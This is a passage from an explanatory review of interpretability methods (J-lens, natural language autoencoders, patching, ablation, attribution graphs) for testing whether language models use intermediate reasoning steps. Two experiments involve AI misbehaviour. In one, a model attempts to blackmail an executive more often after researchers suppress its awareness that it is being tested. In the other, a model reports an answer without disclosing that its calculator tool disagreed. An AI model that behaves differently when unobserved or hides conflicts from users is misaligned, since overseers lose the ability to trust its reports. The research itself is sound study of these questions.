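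The J-lens also works only in some layers. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, become informative at about 38% of its depth, and mainly show the next token from about 92%. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts the model could put into words or the lens can't read them. The errors Yan and colleagues measured suggest the lens is at least partly responsible.

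### Reading a calculation

Arithmetic is a good test of a readout because the expected intermediate values are easy to work out. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The natural steps are 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49.

None of the three values showed up in the first third of the model. They then rose through the ranking together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The value 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 got there only in the final layers.

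The prompt contains none of these numbers, and the model wrote only the last. Their order suggests that the model added 4 and 17 before doubling the sum. It could instead have multiplied out the bracket, adding 4 × 2 and 17 × 2 to get 42 without computing 21. The joint rise before the values separate is harder to explain, and may mean that the model makes rough estimates of all three before it computes any of them exactly.

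A lens built from effects on output might only show guesses about the next word. To rule this out in one case, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the rest of the word in the last layers. In repeated trials, the target almost never appeared in the readout unless the prompt mentioned it. However, just mentioning the target made it appear nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. If the prompt already mentions a value, finding that value in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model calculated it.

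### Intermediates with long names

Because the J-lens has one direction per token, it can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens found the single-token intermediates well, but its success fell sharply as the names got longer. An intermediate such as a composer may therefore be missing from the readout because his name is several tokens long.

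Their proposed remedy, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally come next. The researchers average the model's activations at that point and use the averages to find a direction for the whole word. The method worked about equally well for intermediates of every length. But the directions come from contexts in which the model is about to say the word, and like the tuned lens, the method sometimes gives the final answer instead of an intermediate step. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and measures how well it matches the activation.

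Even with a complete vocabulary, these readouts would be lists of words. Unlike a sentence, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't show how the three are related.

### Putting an activation into another prompt

Patchscopes uses a language model to put an activation into words. Researchers take an activation from the model they are studying and insert it into a second forward pass on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The model running this second pass then continues the text. This needs no training if the same model runs both passes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) compares Patchscopes with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the model that describes the activations to answer questions about them and gives it the activations from every token position.

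LIT and Patchscopes had both done well on tests such as naming a country's currency from activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a describing model that saw only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, it did better than both methods. These tests therefore can't show that a description reveals anything beyond the input.

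In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most of the tasks. A model that describes activations could likewise be recovering the input text internally and answering from it.

To test which model's knowledge the descriptions contain, Li and colleagues invented people with details such as favourite foods and sports, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. When the details matched stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to zero when they also made up the countries. The descriptions didn't convey the facts even though the model under study had learned them.

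They also did the reverse, training only the describing model on the invented people. The model under study had not been trained on these people, so an accurate translation of its activations should have contained no correct answers. LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers. Patchscopes also produces one output per layer and is counted as correct if any of them contains the answer. But guessing alone is unlikely to produce scores near 50%.

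The describing model can fill in steps from its own knowledge, which is a serious problem for checking multi-step reasoning. Suppose it mentions Texas when describing an activation from the Dallas question. It has also learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have recovered only "Dallas" from the activation and added the state itself. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters. Larger models may describe activations more faithfully, but they would also be better at filling in missing steps.

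### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) include a check on the description. One model, the verbalizer, writes a text z about an activation h. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both to reduce the average error:

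error = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it is perfect:

fraction explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Both models start as copies of the model under study. A language model has never had to describe an activation, so the verbalizer is first trained on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

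NLA descriptions can be far more informative than a list of words. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing the computation supported this.

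But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a false description can still help with that. NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. One description falsely stated that a passage on Korean history mentioned a particular source. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Researchers can check all these claims against the text, but they can't use it to check whether the model was thinking of Texas.

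*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLA descriptions reveal unwritten mathematical reasoning. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems immediately with just a number, and used an NLA to describe its activation just before the answer. A judge model checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Scores improved early in the NLA's training but later fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details of the reasoning may contribute little to reconstruction, so training replaces them with information that helps more. In the extreme case, an NLA could satisfy its objective by repeating the input text.

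Even a high score on this test would be hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that had recovered the problem could generate a plausible method that wasn't the one the model used. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, but this only worked for claims the judge could check.

NLAs also appear to do more than rewrite the input, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to describing activations in words. The paper tests verbalizers on twelve models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though nobody had trained the verbalizers on these versions of the models. The hints could have given some of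 the words away, however. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not readily give when asked, although the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could work it out from the text.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which the J-lens could read a concept that the model wasn't using for its task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about as often when the model had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

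The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. Sonnet could continue a passage while breaking its lines at roughly the right width, which requires some record of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, so the model had the information all along in a form that the J-lens couldn't read. Likewise, failing to find Texas in the J-space would not prove that the model answered the Dallas question by a shortcut.

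A readout can show steps in the right order even if the model didn't use one to compute the next. If Opus 4.5 computes 42 and adds 7, the readout should show 42 and then 49. It could show the same if the model computes 42 but gets 49 without using it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the 42 in the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

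## How do researchers test whether a step was used and not merely present?

If Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by adding 7 to 42, it should answer 57 when researchers replace the 42 in its internal activations with a 50.

Gurnee and colleagues made such changes by first averaging the model's activations over many prompts with one intermediate value and over many with another. They then added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at a single layer. The answer changed to the one the new value implied, but only when they added the difference at certain depths: around 71% of the way through the model for the 21, around 79% for the 42, and in the last few layers for the 49. The J-lens had shown each number at the same depths, although they didn't use it to construct these changes. Changing the 42 changed what the model computed next, so the model was using it.

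### Patching and ablation

The crudest kind of patching replaces the whole residual stream at one token with the one from another prompt. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had to name the capital of the country containing a given city. Researchers replaced the activation at the city's name with one from a city in another country. The model then gave the other country's capital 82% to 84% of the time when they patched at a layer from 4 to 12, 58% of the time at layer 20, and never at layer 24. Patching the last token of the prompt instead had almost no effect up to layer 20 and always worked at layer 24.

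By layer 24 the last token already holds the answer, so a patch there only copies the answer from one prompt to the other. The patches at the city's name are ambiguous too, because they copy everything the model has stored about the city. A model that had memorised a direct link from each city to a capital would produce the same results.

Researchers can avoid this problem by patching between prompts whose second steps differ. The prediction, as *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) defines it, is then

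predicted answer = f(x)

where x is the intermediate from the prompt that supplies the activation, and f is the second step of the prompt that receives it. In one example, the receiving prompt reaches 2 and then adds three. The supplying prompt reaches 12, and its final answer is 11. If the model uses the patched 12 as its intermediate, it should answer 12 + 3 = 15. An answer of 11 would mean that the patch had copied the other prompt's answer, and an answer of 5 would mean that it had done nothing.

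In 384 trials of this design on multimodal models, which process images as well as text, no patch produced the predicted answer, and only 13 changed the answer. The models may still have used the step, because each patch replaced only one token's activation at one layer, and a model may store the same value in several places.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) successfully used a similar design on questions about small invented worlds of people and objects. Researchers transplanted the contents of a suspected workspace, a shared store for intermediate results, from one prompt into a second. Answers that combined the transplanted intermediate result with the rest of the second prompt rose from 77 to 513 out of 1,024. Without intervention, the models answered 508 questions correctly, so the transplanted results worked about as well as the models' own. Switching the workspace off reduced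 correct answers to 120.

Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. To remove a direction v from an activation h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h(ablated) = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

If removing a direction v from a model's activations makes the model worse at a task, the model probably needed something that v represents. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues used this method, called ablation, to check probes. They found the direction a probe relied on, removed it and measured how far the model's performance fell.

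A probe can rely on information that the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's true-or-false answer changed the answer much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

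### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens to swap one concept for another while changing as little else as possible. To turn a spider into an ant, they take the J-lens directions for the two words, v₁ and v₂, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. They then calculate

c = V⁺h

h(patched) = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by it gives two numbers, the amounts of v₁ and v₂ that together come closest to h. (Measuring h against each direction separately would count any overlap between them twice.) The symbol σ means that the two numbers change places. If c₁ is the amount of "spider" and c₂ the amount of "ant", the formula simplifies to

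h(patched) = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" therefore loses 4 units of "spider" and gains 4 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

The researchers applied this swap at every token of the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt. One example is weak evidence, since few numbers are plausible leg counts and a model that the swap had merely disrupted might also output 6.

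Other swaps had effects that are less likely to be accidental. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the model was using its planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

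In another prompt, the model had to choose between A and B after a series of choices that ended in A. According to the prompt, the last result had made the model either happy or sad. The readout contained words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping these words between versions reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda finds this result particularly compelling because he sees no good reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt unless it first chooses a strategy and then uses it to pick the letter.

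### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap more systematically on 50 two-hop questions. They replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the model's top answer became the one the replacement implied. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a 52% success rate for the J-lens swap on a Qwen model, so the effect also occurs outside Anthropic's models.

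The failed swaps may mean that the models took shortcuts on those questions, or that the J-lens direction is a poor match for the model's own representation of the concept. In a larger test, prompts named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a related fact, such as the country's capital, language or continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words.

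Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was weakly active before the swap. In many of them, the new answer still appeared lower in the model's ranking, which suggests that the swap had the intended effect but was too weak. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in directions that the J-lens doesn't match.

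Long names cause failures too, because the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. The template lens has a direction for the whole name. When the researchers used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven as the model answered a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't produce this change.

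### Which part of the representation matters

The J-lens directions may be only one of several ways in which the model represents an intermediate. To measure how much they matter, the researchers took the directions that they build by averaging over prompts, without the J-lens, and split each one into a J-space part, built from 25 J-lens directions, and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop prompts:

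| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens direction for the intermediate's name | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Rest of the averaged direction | 28% |
| Rest of the averaged direction, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The researchers held the J-space fixed by resetting the intermediate's J-lens amounts to their normal values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into it. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest of the representation affects the answer mostly through the J-space.

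The way the J-lens works may explain part of the difference between 61% and 28%. Its directions are the ones that make particular words more likely on average, so changing them should affect the output more than changing most other directions. But this alone wouldn't explain why the model gave the specific answer the new intermediate implied.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do with most of its J-space missing. At every token, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions over a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing it could stop the model from saying an answer it had already found. Sonnet normally answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, but under the heaviest ablation its accuracy fell almost to zero.

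General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the fall in two-hop accuracy. Ablation disturbed most predictions in ordinary text much less, and it barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. However, it also hurt translation, summarising and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. Many trivia questions need only one fact, so the fall in two-hop accuracy could partly come from trouble recalling facts rather than from losing the intermediate.

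The researchers ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They attribute this to written results staying in the text, where the model can reread them, so the J-space no longer has to hold them.

The rule about likely next tokens may also have contributed. When a model is about to write a number, that number is usually one of its ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation does not remove it. If the model answers directly, an intermediate number may never become a likely next token, and the ablation can remove it.

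Ablations are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. In a test scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing a set of directions like these cut the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. It may have been using its suspicion to decide how to behave. Nanda suggests that the ablation may instead have only stopped the model from writing certain words, whose absence then affected the rest of the response. He still expects some real effect, because without the ablation the model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

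### France and Paris

The swaps could also succeed without two-step reasoning, as in Nanda's example about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model's directions for France and Paris might overlap like this:

France = Frenchness + country

Paris = Frenchness + capital city

The model could get "Frenchness" from "champagne" and, at the same time, "capital city" from the wording of the question. Adding the two would give Paris without using France as a step.

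Swapping France for China would still change the answer to Beijing. According to the simplified formula above, the swap adds a multiple of China − France, and if Chinese names follow the same pattern,

China − France = Chineseness − Frenchness = Beijing − Paris

Swapping the countries would therefore push the activation in the same direction as swapping the capitals, and both swaps should work about equally well in the same layers. If the model instead finds France first and uses it to find Paris, swapping the countries should work better in a range of layers where the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

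On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda accepts this as good evidence against his alternative. But the comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how the model answered the other questions.

Swapping the answer worked better throughout on Qwen 3.6 27B, but Nanda's team had to use new questions that this weaker model could answer. Nanda suspects these questions were too easy, which is plausible because they included pairs like France and Paris, but confirming this would require a test with harder questions. The team reproduced Anthropic's results for questions in other languages but not for rhymes or arithmetic, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes by the team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. So for two-hop questions, the evidence that swaps reveal a real intermediate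 step is much better for Claude than for Qwen. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a 52% success rate, but this doesn't change the comparison, because swaps could also succeed if France and Paris were linearly related.

The explanation is less convincing for some questions. Cats and horses both have four legs, for instance, so the direction for "four" can't contain much that is specific to either animal.

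Arithmetic provides a clearer test. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the number 63 into Sonnet 4.5's activations in place of different intermediates:

| Swap | New top answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

A fixed association between 63 and a single answer couldn't produce both 70 and 133. The model must have applied different operations to 63, depending on which intermediate value 63 replaced. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

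### Spanish passages and line breaks

A model may use a representation for one task and not for another, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it named the wrong language after a swap but went on writing in the right one. The researchers tried other tasks too, on eight passages. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped Spanish for French at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
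|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed only some of the answers, although "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task. The model still writes Spanish after the swap, so it must represent the language somewhere, but it appears to use a different representation for writing. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point to similar cases in people. For example, a visual illusion can change what people report seeing without necessarily changing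 how they move.

The result also depends on which layers researchers change. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Testing only whether the model could name the country described would have missed the role of the earlier layers.

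An activation can also influence a model's next words without influencing its conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment on models that mention candidate answers while writing out their reasoning. Researchers replaced the activation before one mention with one from a mention of a different candidate. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The experiment was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

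Line breaks are the opposite case, because Sonnet uses line length to place them although the readout doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eleven passages by swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties. The swap didn't move the line breaks while the model continued a passage. When the researchers asked how long a line was, which brings numbers into the readout, the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S.

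When the model breaks lines, it seems to use a record of their length that the J-lens can neither read nor change. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped a step, because the model may hold the intermediate result in a form that the swap doesn't change.

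## What does Anthropic's Dallas experiment show about multi-step reasoning?

Researchers can swap a spider for an ant only if they already suspect that the model is using "spider". In March 2025, before the J-lens existed, Lindsey and colleagues tried to find a model's steps without guessing them first. They mapped the computation behind a single answer, looked for steps on the map and then tested those steps in the model. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It completed their introductory prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin", and the map contained a Texas step. When the researchers replaced the Texas part of the model's activations with a California one, the model answered "Sacramento".

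How much this proves depends partly on how they made the map.

### A stand-in for the MLPs

A neuron in an MLP usually responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, instead uses features, which are units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate all of the model's MLPs.

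Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream x(ℓ) there. The activations of the features in layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where W_enc(ℓ) is a matrix that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero. In an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. A cross-layer feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over that layer and the earlier ones:

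ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training minimises the sum of two losses, where y(ℓ) is the real MLP output:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features i of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

The researchers choose the constants λ and c. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's output vectors. The reconstruction loss falls as the transcoder becomes more accurate, and the sparsity loss adds a penalty for each active feature. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a very active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one, so the total loss is lowest when a few features are strongly active on each token.

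The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues did much of their checking on a smaller 18-layer research model, whose largest transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

These errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once, because each layer then works from slightly wrong inputs. With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model kept the same top prediction on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or predicted with very high confidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also finds that imitating each layer well doesn't guarantee imitating the whole model well. Its transcoders had reconstruction errors similar to those of simplified versions of the models' own neurons,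 but the models built from transcoders differed substantially more from the original models in their predictions.

### From the stand-in to a graph

A replacement whose output differs from the model's so often can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original forward pass, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the numbers that rescale the residual stream.

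The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because the corrections guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve around one point, which matches the curve at that point. The two models may still respond differently when something changes.

Holding these parts fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. The edge from a source s to a target t is

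A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the paths between them that don't pass through another feature. Some of these paths stay at one token, and others run through attention to a later token. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and the corrections. The nodes for the corrections, called error nodes, have no incoming edges because the method does not explain how the corrections arise.

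### Adding up the routes

A feature can affect the answer directly or through other features. To add up all these routes, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The table shows a made-up graph with four nodes:

| Target | Edge from Dallas | Edge from error node | Edge from Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
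| Texas | 8 | 2 | none |
| Austin | 3 | −2 | 5 |

Both rows have absolute values that add up to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source:

| A | Dallas | Error node | Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

A contains the routes with one edge, A² those with two, A³ those with three, and so on. The influence matrix B is their sum:

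B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a route is the product of its edges. From Dallas through Texas to Austin, this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. No route here has three edges, so the influences on Austin are:

| Source | Direct (A) | Through Texas (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Error node | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Texas | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

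In this example, slightly more of Dallas's influence goes through Texas than around it. However, influence has no sign, so the error node's direct edge counts towards the node's influence even though it made "Austin" less likely.

The 0.7 for Dallas is also the graph's replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. On one real prompt, which the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Later improvements have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) selects active features across all layers together instead of layer by layer, which raises the score by 0.04 for the same number of active features. A high score does not guarantee accurate reconstruction. The transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest score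 because it had more active features, which created more routes around error nodes.

### Pruning and grouping

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. In the example, the influences on Austin add up to 1.5, and Dallas and Texas account for 1.2 of that, or exactly 80%. Pruning would therefore remove the error node from the graph, even though it contributed to the answer.

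Researchers do the rest of the work by hand. They label each feature by reading passages that activate it, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". This takes judgement. For example, one of Haiku's Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government, and the researchers included it in the Texas group because only its connection with Texas seemed relevant to this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed. An experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours.

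Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust a group afterwards to make a result look better.

### The Texas step

In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the model likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features and also directly raise the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, without going through the Texas features.

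These results describe the stand-in, so the researchers then altered Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

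For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues first analysed the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a graph of the same shape, with California in place of Texas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. They suggest that these places may fit less naturally into a mechanism that was working with states.

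The prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced the new answer. This is good evidence that Haiku represents Texas while answering this prompt, and that later layers use that representation to choose a capital. For this prompt, the experiment supports the first three of the five claims: the answer is right, researchers can read the intermediate step, and changing that step changes the answer as predicted.

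The experiment doesn't establish that the Texas route accounts for most of the effect. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, and they often have to activate replacement features well above their usual level. A strong enough push could overcome a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. Nanda's point about France and Paris also applies, since the California features may carry a general "Californianness" that favours Sacramento. To address this, Anthropic's later J-lens experiments compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer, but the Dallas experiment did not include this comparison.

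### Results that the method guarantees

Some of the changes inside the model are weaker evidence than they appear because of how the researchers intervene. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and a change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next, so adding the feature's effect at each layer in turn could count it twice. The researchers avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them at those values, so only the layers after the range can react freely.

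A direct effect that the graph predicts is therefore bound to appear within the range. Ameisen and colleagues describe a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. If researchers inhibit A, B falls automatically, so the real test is whether C and the word's likelihood also change. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the fall in the Texas features may have been largely automatic in this way. But the model's answer also changed from Austin to other state capitals, which was not automatic, and they regard such changes in output as the most important evidence.

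The researchers usually tried intervening on several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also chose the strength of the intervention by trial and error. Ameisen and colleagues think that strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Choosing the layers and strength this way makes it easier to change a model's answer, but is much less likely to make the model say "Sacramento" in particular.

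### Repeating the swap for other states

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested how much easier it is to suppress an answer than to redirect the model to a different one. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and let attention change in response to the intervention. They grouped features using fixed rules instead of by hand, based on which words activated each feature across a few related prompts. For comparison, they also swapped an equal number of random features in each layer.

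In three of their four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A model that stops saying "Austin" after researchers inhibit Texas is therefore weak evidence for a Texas step. But random features almost never produced the answer that the swap was supposed to give:

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
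|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They also compared their groups with human-made ones on the Dallas prompt, the only prompt that had both. They tried to make the model say "Austin" when it was answering about each of the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with their groups, 38 with the human groups and none with random features. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph worked for at most 6 states, so the labels added information that the influence scores didn't contain.

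These results suggest that the method finds relevant features for many states. They are weaker evidence for the intermediate step, because Birardi and Paulo didn't always swap only the state. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features, adjusted the strength, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The random features had the same number of attempts, so the repeated attempts don't explain the gap between the columns. But a swap that includes the capital's own features can change the answer whether or not the model uses the state, so the 72.8% is not the share of questions on which Gemma reasons through the state.

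### How well the graphs predict the model

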